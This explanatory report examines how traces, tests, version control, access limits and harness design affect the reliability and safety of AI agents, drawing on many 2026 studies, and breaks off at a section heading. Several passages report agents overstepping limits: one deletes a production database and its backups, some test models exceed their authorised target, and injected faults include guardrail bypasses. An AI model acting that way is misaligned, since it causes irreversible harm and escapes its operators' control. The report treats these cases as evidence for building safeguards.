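# Logging, testing and version control for AI agents: what safe deployment requires

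## What surrounds an AI agent, and why it affects reliability

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the task and the results so far and chooses a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, search the web and operate other programs. An agent's reliability depends partly on the model and partly on what people have built around the model: records of the agent's actions, tests, version history, limits on access, and ways to stop the agent and undo its work. Most of the evidence about these supports comes from coding agents, the kind researchers have studied most.

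### One run, from bug report to deployment

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault and deploy the fix. A language model on its own only writes text, as Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, so a program has to sit between the model and the shop's code. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the code for "tax", and the program runs the search and returns a list of files. The model's next requests are to read one of the files, run the existing tests, change two lines, run the tests again, and run the command that puts the new code on the live servers. One execution like this, from the instruction until the agent stops, is a run. The program around the model is the agent harness, which runs this loop of requests and results, supplies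 the tools and the context (the text the model sees), and enforces permissions. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision", and many of the other supports depend on this separation between the model's request and the harness's action.

The harness can save a trace, which is an ordered record of each model call, tool call and result, with times and software versions. If the shop's totals are wrong the next morning, the trace shows which lines the agent changed and which test results it had read before deploying. Observability is how well someone can tell from recorded data what a system did and why.

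Tests can stop the bad fix earlier if the developer makes deployment wait until they pass. Tests used this way are a gate, a check that must pass before a change or an action can go ahead. A test gate is usually meant to catch regressions, where something that worked before a change fails after it. For example, the new tax code might calculate tax correctly for discounted orders but break the calculation for gift cards.

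If the bad fix goes live anyway, the developer can use version control, a system that stores every change to files with its author and time and can restore earlier states. A rollback is a return to an earlier saved state. A checkpoint is a saved state from which someone can restore a run or a workspace. Rolling back the code does not help customers who have already paid the wrong amount. They need compensation, in this case a refund. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can roll back.

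Under least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task needs, so it can read and edit the code that calculates tax but cannot open the customer database. The agent can do all its work before deployment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. The shop can also use a staged release, running the new code on 2% of orders first and on more only if the totals are correct. A staged release also works for a new version of the agent itself.

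Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the model's surroundings and leaving the model alone. They use a similar example, an agent that adds a feature to a large repository. Without outside help, they write, the model has to keep the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work in a fragile prompt. They support their claim about reliability with argument and references to other surveys, so it still needs to be tested in experiments.

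### Two kinds of harness

The word "harness" has a second meaning, and confusing the two leads people to misread results. An evaluation harness gives an agent test tasks in a controlled environment and grades the results. The shop's developers might collect fifty old bugs, give the agent a fresh copy of the code for each, and use the evaluation harness to run every task and count the successes. The harness's grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against grading a run by what the agent says it did. In its example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

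An evaluation harness runs the agent harness and the model together, so the score measures their combined performance. If a team replaces the agent harness but keeps the model, it can no longer rely on the old score.

Faults in the surrounding software can also be mistaken for faults of the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs in which a coordinating agent directed several others. In 26 of these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected the coordinator's request and crashed the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had already named an agent responsible for each failure, and for 21 of the 25 they chose an agent other than the coordinator. A developer who trusted those labels would have tried to fix the wrong component.

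### How errors accumulate

The tax fix might take a hundred steps. If every step has to be right, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, a run of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per step, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the agent fails nearly two runs in three. The chance of success drops below one half for runs of 69 steps or more.

A check after each step that catches and repairs 80% of the errors would cut the share of steps that stay wrong from 1% to 0.2%. The success rate over 100 steps would then be about 82% (0.998^100). Without the check, the model would have to make a fifth as many errors to reach that rate. But a check can also introduce errors. If this one spoils one correct step in a thousand, the share of wrong steps rises to about 0.3% and the success rate falls to 74%.

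Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The research organisation METR rates an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes half the time. Ord proposed that if the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work, this horizon is a half-life, and the horizon for 80% success is about a third as long. By the same formula, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

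Ord has since withdrawn the assumption. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later conclusion that the risk declines as a task goes on, but shows that the horizon curves cannot support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with no errors, and the other half are hard, with 98% reliability per step. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but the success rate over 100 steps is 57%, compared with the 37% that the simple formula gives. The risk stays constant during a run in both groups, but it appears to fall in the pooled results because, after a while, most of the runs still going are easy ones. Running each task several times can distinguish a real decline in risk from differences in difficulty, under assumptions that Zhao lists and that METR's data cannot verify. Zhao's reanalysis of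 those data found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model, and for five frontier models in an earlier release the estimates suggested a rising risk.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the multiplication rule directly in *APIFlow-Bench*, giving 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks, each involving calls to simulated web services. After excluding the chains that no model passed, they found that success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on 20-subtask chains. The models still did 33 percentage points better on the long chains than the product of their subtask rates predicts. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which checks the final answer, the final state and only those earlier states on which something later depends. The median passing run on a 20-subtask chain used 14 calls, so many of the nominal subtasks were not necessary steps. *p*^*N* is therefore useful as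 a baseline for reasoning about long runs, but it predicts the success of any particular agent poorly.

The independence assumption also fails when one error makes the next more likely, which lowers reliability. Wang and colleagues cite figures for an early coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder edits may explain part of that difference. They also use a model with invented parameters and three states: clean, contaminated (an error is present but the run could still recover) and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Survival in this model depends heavily on the recovery rate. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, but about 60% survive if a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming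 clean again.

Real agents seem to recover badly from errors. In the main part of their study, Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Typically, the agents tried a different next action but kept the assumption behind the error. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. Nobody has yet checked these annotations against human ones, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents recover and succeed. Still, the 80% in the worked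 example above assumes that errors are both caught and repaired, and in these runs many errors were caught but almost none were repaired.

### From wrong steps to permanent harm

A run can complete its task and do damage on the way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a benchmark of 328 office-style tasks with planted risks, in which 66% of 6,560 trials both finished the task and set off a predefined signal of unsafe behaviour. Planted risks give no estimate of how often harm occurs in ordinary use, but they do show that a success rate can miss it. Harm needs a separate calculation, and a simple one multiplies four factors:

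permanent losses = runs × rate of harmful attempts × share not blocked × share not undone

A harmful action can be undone only if someone notices it in time, so the share of harmful actions not undone is 1 − (share noticed in time × share of those undone). The table shows the calculation for 10,000 runs, using illustrative values.

| Stage | Assumed value | Harmful actions remaining | Supports that change the value |
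|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1 per 1,000 runs | 10 | testing the agent before release, staged release |
| Blocked | 90% | 1 | least privilege, sandbox, gates |
| Noticed in time | 90% of the rest | 1 (0.9 noticed, 0.1 missed) | traces, monitoring |
| Undone | 80% of those noticed | 0.28 | version control, checkpoints, compensation |

This gives an expected 0.28 permanent losses, or roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one if losses occur independently. With ten times as many runs and the same supports, the expected number would rise to 2.8.

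Changing one value at a time shows which improvements help most. Blocking 95% of attempts instead of 90% halves the losses to 0.14. If undo always worked, losses would be 0.10, all from cases nobody noticed in time. If every case were noticed in time but undo worked only as well as before, losses would be 0.20. How soon someone must notice depends on the action. A deleted file can be recovered until the last backup expires, but a confidential email can't be recalled once the recipient has read it.

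### When supports fail together

Multiplying the shares assumes that harmful actions that get past the block are as easy to notice and undo as any others, which is often untrue. A failure domain is everything that a single fault or action can damage, and two supports in the same failure domain do not provide two layers of protection. In Jarmak's example, an agent deleted a production database, and the backups could not be recovered because the same credentials gave access to both.

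Suppose half of the harmful actions that get past the block use a credential that also reaches the backups, so nobody can undo them. That half causes 0.5 permanent losses and the other half causes 0.14, for a total of 0.64. Permanent losses have more than doubled, even though the block stops as many attempts as before and the backups work whenever someone tests them alone.

Harmful attempts can cluster too. A faulty update may cause the same mistake in thousands of runs in one afternoon. An average of 0.28 losses could mean a 1% chance of 28 losses at once, and a business that could absorb one loss might not survive 28. This is the main reason to try a new version on a small share of the work first.

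The supports are also software and can have faults. Joshi built an agent harness and checked it against a list of 30 requirements, also written by Joshi. The harness met 11, failed 14, and was not tested on the other 5. In one failure, it stored a reply that had been cut off midway as if it were complete, which would have misled anyone reading that trace later. Each team would therefore need to measure the shares in the model on its own system.

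### What "precondition" can mean

People who call logging, testing or version control a precondition for deploying agents may mean that deployment is unsafe without these practices, or that deployment is safe once they are in place. They may also be making the weaker claim that these practices make deployment safer.

The model of permanent harm helps to separate these claims. Whether a support is necessary depends on what else is in place and how much loss the team accepts. For example, a team that will accept 0.3 expected losses per 10,000 runs would need a way to undo actions if the other values in the table stayed the same, because without one they give 1.0. If the team could block 97% of attempts, it would reach 0.3 without undoing anything. The claim that a support makes deployment safe is harder still to defend, because no single support controls every factor. A version history, for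 instance, cannot recall an email. Only the claim that a support makes deployment safer can readily be tested by direct experiment, by running the same agent with and without the support and comparing the results.

The support an agent needs also depends on what it is about to do. A prototype in a sandbox can do without much of what the tax-fixing agent needs before it gets the deployment command. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to set up a complex evaluation harness on day one, and leaves evaluations to a second phase, once the agent can handle routine work for its own developers. Anthropic recommends starting early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Each company is generalising from its own practice, and neither offers a comparison. They disagree about when to build tests during development, and their advice doesn't settle what an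 agent needs before it may touch a live system.

Some supports are worth adopting before experiments prove that they work. Jarmak ranked 52 practices by the consequences of neglecting them and found practically no relation between a practice's rank and whether strong evidence supported it (a correlation of −0.004). She graded the evidence herself, without independent reviewers. Access limits ranked first, based on two practitioners' reports. She recommends them anyway because the mechanism can be inspected: if one credential can destroy both the data and the backup, the danger exists whether or not anyone has counted the incidents. A team can also test the remedy by attempting the forbidden deletion on a disposable copy and confirming that it is blocked. This test shows whether the block works for that action under that configuration, but not how often harmful attempts occur.

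## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the model

To measure what an agent harness contributes, a researcher can run one model on the same tasks under two harnesses and compare the results task by task. Suppose the online shop's agent fixes 30 of 50 old bugs with harness A and 38 with harness B. If B fixed every bug A did plus 8 more, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. If B fixed 14 bugs that A missed and missed 6 that A fixed, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. Language models also vary from run to run, so each task needs several runs under each harness.

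Everything except the part being tested has to stay the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses on the same medical tasks, with the same environments, model version, serving software, context window and time limit. Even then, swapping whole harnesses changes the prompts, tools, retry rules and stopping rules at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. An ablation removes or changes one component, so it can show whether that component mattered. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) reports an ablation of an agent's written instructions on 2,133 tasks. In one condition, the agent got guidance meant for a different family of tasks, which helps to separate the value of the advice from the effect of giving the model more text.

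### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that an agent plays without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

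The headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at a lower one. With both harnesses at the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At the "low" setting they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so the effect of the harness ranged from 36 to 81 points depending on the effort. ARC Prize reports no repeated runs or uncertainty intervals, but gaps this large at all six settings are unlikely to be noise.

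OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The explanation is plausible, but the headline comparison changed both settings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

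OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. ARC Prize keeps the plain harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and now publishes both scores. Either choice is defensible as long as nobody compares a score from one setup with a score from the other. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also printed the comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

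### Harness-Bench

Changing the harness usually matters less than it did for Astra. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison. It tested ten models under seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 274 tasks such as updating business records and repairing software. Another 26 tasks involved images and other media. A program checks the finished work and gives credit for each completed part. It sets the score to zero if the agent tampered with protected resources, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action.

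On the 274 general tasks, the best harness beat the worst by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. No harness was best for every model. GLM-5.3, for example, completed 22.3% of the tasks in full with Codex and 35.8% with OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and comparing the best of seven harnesses with the worst exaggerates the difference between typical ones. They give intervals for a few pairs, including one with GPT-5.6 Sol in which the harness Nanobot scored 6.6 points below OpenClaw (95% interval 3.0 to 10.2) and cost three times as much. If other comparisons are similarly noisy, the best of seven equally good harnesses would beat the worst by roughly 3.4 points through luck. The observed gaps are larger, but noise could still account for part of a 5-point gap.

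Other studies report wider ranges. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark where the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model (29.4). *Mingbird* (2026) cites a pre-registered comparison with differences of up to 28 points for a single model. These ranges depend heavily on the worst harness included. Without Goose and Nanobot, Qwen's gap in Harness-Bench would shrink from 39.2 points to 6.8.

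The traces show some of what went wrong in those two harnesses. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and in 261 inspected runs Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to read a file. Other models used the command line instead. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot removed a tool's result to save space before it reached the model. A team could find faults like these in its own traces and fix them without changing the model.

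Smaller differences often change direction from one model to the next. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports tests of five model families on 570 cases, with three runs per case, under both a harness associated with each family and Inspect, a general framework for testing agents. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher with its own harness than with Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower, while the intervals for the other three families included or touched zero. Qwen's results differed between its two harnesses on 134 cases, but 75 of those favoured one harness and 59 the other, so most of the differences cancelled out in the totals. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can also reverse which of two models ranks higher. A team choosing a model from a published ranking therefore needs to know which harness was used.

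Agents may differ more in how much text they process than in how often they succeed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses and two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates were within 8 points of each other, and only the largest gap had an interval that excluded zero, but the amount of text the models processed per solved task differed 40-fold.

### BOBA and the case for a minimal harness

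Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found no benefit from replacing a minimal harness. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change the project's developers once made, and the tests those developers wrote stay hidden from the agent. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code it left after the previous one. After each submission, a grader runs the hidden tests for every request so far. The agent gets no feedback from the grader, and the next request follows whether or not the work was correct.

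A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. Under mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, ten models completed between 39% and 67% of chains, averaging 51% over eight attempts per chain. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. The agents fixed some of these regressions before the end of the chain, so a score based only on the final code misses those.

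Cuadron and Gupta then ran four of the models under three other harnesses on 58 chains. The table gives the difference from mini-swe-agent in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Chains completed with mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 of 58 | −13.8 [−26.7, −1.7] | −8.6 [−21.3, 3.4] | −6.9 [−17.5, 3.6] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 of 58 | −6.9 [−15.5, 0.0] | 0.0 [−9.3, 10.0] | −15.5 [−27.3, −4.7] |
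| Kimi K3 | 30 of 58 | −5.2 [−17.9, 7.8] | −3.4 [−15.3, 8.1] | −13.8 [−26.8, 0.0] |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 of 58 | −29.3 [−42.1, −16.9] | −17.2 [−28.6, −7.0] | −13.8 [−24.6, −4.5] |

Five of the twelve intervals lie entirely below zero, and none lies entirely above it. The highest upper limit is 10 points, so a large gain from any of these harnesses is unlikely. This result counts against the expectation that a harness with more features automatically helps.

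The evidence that fuller harnesses do harm is weaker. Two of the five negative intervals are for pi, which is a minimal harness, so only three of the eight comparisons with a fuller harness have intervals below zero. Two of those three are for GLM-5.3-Flash. It had regressions in 15 of its 58 chains under mini-swe-agent and in 36 under Codex CLI, whereas the count for the other models never changed by more than four chains. Each harness had only one attempt per chain, and the three comparisons for a model share one baseline run. If that run went unusually well by chance, all three differences would look worse than they are.

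A fuller harness can work better on a different kind of task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with five harnesses on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The model's mean reward was lowest with pi, at 0.30, and highest with OpenHands, at 0.57. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the interval for the difference is roughly 0.10 to 0.44. The closely related Opus 5.5 completed 35 of BOBA's chains with pi and 34 with OpenHands.

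### Adding one outside check

In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta added one component to the minimal harness. If a hidden test failed after any request but the last, the component sent the agent a message that outside verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. All ten models completed more of the 280 chains, with gains of 1.1 to 22.1 points and seven of the ten intervals above zero. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. In a control with three of the models, a fresh conversation without the message did not reduce failures on the next request, so the gain seems to come from the information in the message.

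The agents could not supply that information themselves. When the models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly 53% of the time. In this experiment the message came from the developers' hidden tests, which a team asking for something new would not have. An imperfect check may still be worth having. In a separate trial with two models and 100 chains, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain.

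The extra repair round also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3.2 to 8.9 points, and four of the ten intervals excluded zero. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fresh conversation, in which the agent had to rediscover the earlier work before fixing it. Looking only at completed chains would have shown the improvement but missed the new regressions.

### How often studies isolate the harness

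*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) audited 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their configurations, 191 included at least one comparison that changed only the harness. The 191 count is generous, because the audit treated a factor as fixed whenever a paper described no change in it, even if the paper never reported its value. In 115 experiments, at least one comparison changed the model along with the harness.

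Only 15 of the 325 experiments came with the exact version of every harness, and only 31 with traces of every attempt. Harnesses change quickly, so someone repeating an experiment with only the harness's name could easily test different software. Baltes and Treude cite a study of 35 releases of one coding harness, in which the number of tokens (fragments of words) processed per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 with the same model and no gain in success.

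The audit relied on language models for most of its screening and coding, and two of them disagreed on 8.5% of the codes. Human coders might have disagreed with both models more often than that. This weakness matters less for the finding that version numbers were missing, which is simple to check and requires less judgement than classifying the comparisons.

### The H0 to H3 ladder

*AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) proposes a standard way to add support in steps while the model, task and code stay the same. At H0, the agent gets only the task description and the repository. H1 adds a list of tools and test commands, with rules for using them. H2 adds project documentation, a list of known failures and a file for tracking the state of the work. H3 adds fixed checks and a procedure in which the agent reproduces the fault, diagnoses it before editing, and reports evidence for each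 requirement.

Zhong and Zhu ran the ladder on one small task, fixing a login program that handled empty passwords wrongly, with one run at each level. All four runs produced a working fix, so the trial cannot show that any level raises the success rate. The higher levels did leave more evidence, including a tool trace from H1 upwards and a log of the reproduced fault at H3. Zhong and Zhu class the H0 run as a verified success, although under their own rule a run without a verification procedure counts as unverified.

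Zhong and Zhu leave trials with many tasks and several models to future work. Those trials would still compare bundles of changes, since the step from H2 to H3 adds five things at once. They would also measure the value of checks only for agents that already have documentation. Zhong and Zhu count permission limits among the eleven jobs of a harness, but no level of the ladder adds them separately, so it cannot measure what least privilege contributes.

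### Whether better models make scaffolding unnecessary

Some results suggest that much of the work on harnesses may lose its value if models keep improving. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the success rate within one coding harness rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when Claude Opus 4 replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ARC-AGI-3, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score under the Standard harness from 7.8% to 62.7%. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models).

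That last pattern disappears when only fully completed tasks count, with a correlation of +0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet it fully completed 23% of tasks with one harness and 32% with another. Astra still gained 36 points at maximum effort when the harness preserved its reasoning. A better model may need less planning advice, but it cannot use information the harness has discarded.

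Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, repeat their earlier argument that the software around a model may lose value as models improve, while a team's specifications, rules and recorded decisions accumulate. They have not tested this argument. Their study of 5,435 code repositories measures only adoption of the practices they describe, and they estimate that 21.7% of projects with agent activity use at least one.

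Access limits are different because they contain the model's mistakes. With the supports in the earlier example, ten harmful attempts led to 0.28 expected permanent losses. A model that made a tenth as many harmful attempts but had no supports would cause one permanent loss, more than three times as many. To match 0.28 without supports, it would have to make harmful attempts about 1/36 as often as the original model. Records also remain useful as the model improves, since a customer may still dispute a charge and someone will need to find out what the agent did.

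Better models can reduce the attempts themselves. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, and how much a zero shows depends on the number of runs. Even no failures in 300 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 1%.

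### What success rates leave out about safety

Harness-Bench penalizes harm by setting a run's score to zero, so its average doesn't distinguish a run that disclosed sensitive data from one that completed nothing. Anyone comparing harnesses for safety would need to count the two separately.

Serious harm may also be too rare for these experiments to detect. If an agent takes a destructive action once in 1,000 runs, a test of 274 runs has about a 24% chance of containing at least one. An experiment would need roughly 47,000 runs under each harness to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new harness halves that rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Planting risks in the tasks makes harmful attempts frequent enough to compare how many each harness blocks.

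An access limit may look useless or harmful in a test of task success. A rule that stops the shop's agent from deleting the customer database doesn't raise its score on tax bugs, and a strict approval step may lower the score by interrupting legitimate work. Baltes and Treude plan to test 16 combinations of five features added to pi, one of which is a permission gate. They will measure success and cost, so their results could show how much the gate hinders work. To find out how many harmful actions the gate stops, they would need tasks in which the agent attempts harmful actions.

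## Recording what an agent does

To count an agent's harmful attempts, in a test or in live use, a team needs a record of what the agent tried to do and what happened next. The same record lets the team work out later why, for example, a customer received the wrong refund. The team has to decide what to record before the first incident, because it can't recover details that the software didn't save.

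### Building a trace

Suppose the online shop now has an agent that refunds customers who paid too much sales tax. The harness gives each run an identifier and attaches it to everything it saves during that run. For each model call and tool call, it saves a span, a record of one operation with a start time, a duration and a status such as "ok" or "error". Each span also has a parent link, the identifier of the span that led to it. A reader can follow these links from a refund back to the model call that requested it, even if several calls ran at the same time.

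Each span should record its inputs and outputs. For a model call, these are the full text that the model read and its reply. For a tool call, they are the arguments (the values passed to the tool, such as an amount) and the result. The harness should save the arguments before the tool runs and the result afterwards. If the trace shows a refund request with no result, something crashed or timed out partway, and someone should ask the payment company whether the money moved.

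The trace also needs the versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, since an update to any of them can change how the agent behaves. It should name the credential each tool used, without storing the secret itself. If the agent and the support staff share a credential, the payment company's records cannot show which of them issued a refund. The trace should also identify the external effect, meaning whatever changed outside the harness. In this example, it should record the payment company's refund number, which the shop can look up to check what happened.

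*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that collects much of this without changes to the agent's code. It wraps the agent's functions so that every call saves a "start" event and then a "complete" or "error" event. The package also saves prompts, replies, any reasoning the model writes out, and the agent's traffic with databases, files and web services. Shared identifiers connect all these records. AlSayyad and colleagues claim the package adds little overhead but report no measurements.

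### Finding the first wrong step

The table shows a run in which the shop told its agent to refund $8.40 of extra tax on order 4417. The same customer had also placed order 4471. Every span has the status "ok".

| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0 s | 7.0 s | Whole run | Refund $8.40 on order 4417 | Message that order 4417 has its refund |
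| 2 | 1 | 0.0 s | 1.8 s | Model call | The instruction | Request to list the customer's orders |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 s | 0.3 s | List orders | Customer 52 | Order 4417, payment P310; order 4471, payment P377 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 s | 2.2 s | Model call | The instruction and the order list | Request to refund $8.40 on payment P377 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.3 s | 1.1 s | Refund | Payment P377, $8.40 | Refund RF90 accepted |
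| 6 | 1 | 5.4 s | 1.6 s | Model call | Everything so far | Message that order 4417 has its refund |

A week later, the shop's accounts show a refund on order 4471 and none on order 4417. The reader starts from the wrong refund, RF90, and works backwards. In span 5, the refund tool worked correctly, because it refunded the payment named in its input. In the parent, span 4, the model requested P377 even though the order list it had read correctly paired order 4417 with P310, so span 4 is the first wrong step. If the tool that lists orders had swapped the two payments in span 3, the fault would have been in that tool, and a better prompt would not have fixed it.

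In general, the first wrong step is the earliest one whose inputs were right but whose output was wrong. To find it, the team needs a record of each step's inputs and outputs. A log with only names, times and statuses would show three successful model calls and two successful tool calls. The team can also use the saved input to rerun span 4, perhaps 50 times, to see how often the model picks the wrong payment and whether a new prompt helps.

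A dashboard of error rates and response times would show this run as healthy. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), warns that conventional log analysis looks for abnormal patterns and so misses failures specific to agents. For example, an agent can finish building a program but leave bugs in it. To notice the wrong refund, the shop has to compare the refund that was issued with the instruction. A nightly program could check that each refunded payment belongs to the order in the task.

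### Whether fuller records help with diagnosis

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how much of a trace is needed to diagnose a fault, using faults much like the wrong refund. They generated 216 faulty traces and 96 clean ones. In each faulty trace, an early step picks a reference to the wrong record, later steps follow it, and a final check reports that the wrong record has changed. Five language models then tried to name the step where the mistake occurred.

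With the full trace, the models identified the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty cases, depending on the model. With only metadata, such as step types, tool names and statuses, they detected nearly every failure but identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always picked the later step that changed the wrong record. Detection was easy because the final check had already flagged the failure. The shop's refund trace contains no such check.

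Zhu and Pu also removed particular kinds of information from 144 of the faulty traces.

| What the models could read | Right step named (range across five models) |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 40.3–100% |
| Full trace without the reference that each step chose | 0% |
| Full trace without the list linking references to records | 9.0–66.0% |
| Full trace without tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
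| Only tool inputs, changes of state, the final check and statuses | 0% |

The zero in the second row is partly due to the design. The faults come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice happened. Without the choice, the two traces are identical, so no reader could have named the right step in more than half of the cases. These synthetic traces also store each choice in a separate field, so the fourth row doesn't show that a team can leave out tool inputs. In the refund trace, the wrong choice appears only in the model's request and the tool's arguments.

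Real failures are much harder to diagnose. The same five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of 218 traces of natural failures from three published agent systems. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the content, the models found no decisive steps.

Some models also blame a single step when the record doesn't contain enough information to identify the faulty one. In one test, two different faults left identical, detailed records, and the models had instructions to answer that the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single step every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. When told to rule out alternatives before naming a step, Opus 5 stopped making this error, but the other two still made it every time. A team that uses a model to read its traces should therefore check the proposed step against the saved inputs and outputs.

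In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools and corrupted responses, into five multi-agent applications. The best of five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, correctly named the type of fault in 24.8% of 250 faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Where the fault had a specific location, the model got both type and location right 22% of the time. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of 25 cases where a tool failed outright, but in only 1 of 25 where a guardrail (a check that should have blocked a forbidden request) was bypassed, because a forged "pass" looks just like a real one.

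When a fault changed something measurable, the models recognised it more often if they were also given a trace from a fault-free run on the same input. With this second trace, one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, improved its recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points. The second trace did not help with bypassed guardrails, which a reader can recognise only by knowing what the policy forbids.

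An ordinary program could easily have found some of the missed faults. Each injected loop contained at least three identical tool calls, yet DeepSeek-v4-pro listed a loop among its top three guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule-based detector, but counting identical calls takes only a few lines of code. It makes sense to write such rules first and use a model for the faults they cannot catch.

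Long traces are another obstacle. The median trace in this benchmark was about 108,000 tokens long. DeepSeek-v4-pro was about as accurate with a summary of one line per span as with the raw trace (24.8% against 21.6%), and the summary cost roughly a ninth as much to process. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that earlier methods locate faults much less accurately as traces grow, and that judging each span separately avoids this decline.

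These experiments measure how well models read traces, not how quickly people repair agents or how much harm better records prevent. In the earlier calculation of permanent losses, records mainly affect the share of harmful actions that someone notices in time. Raising that share from 90% to 99% would cut the expected losses from 0.28 to about 0.21, but these experiments don't show that better traces would raise it that much.

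### OpenTelemetry's conventions

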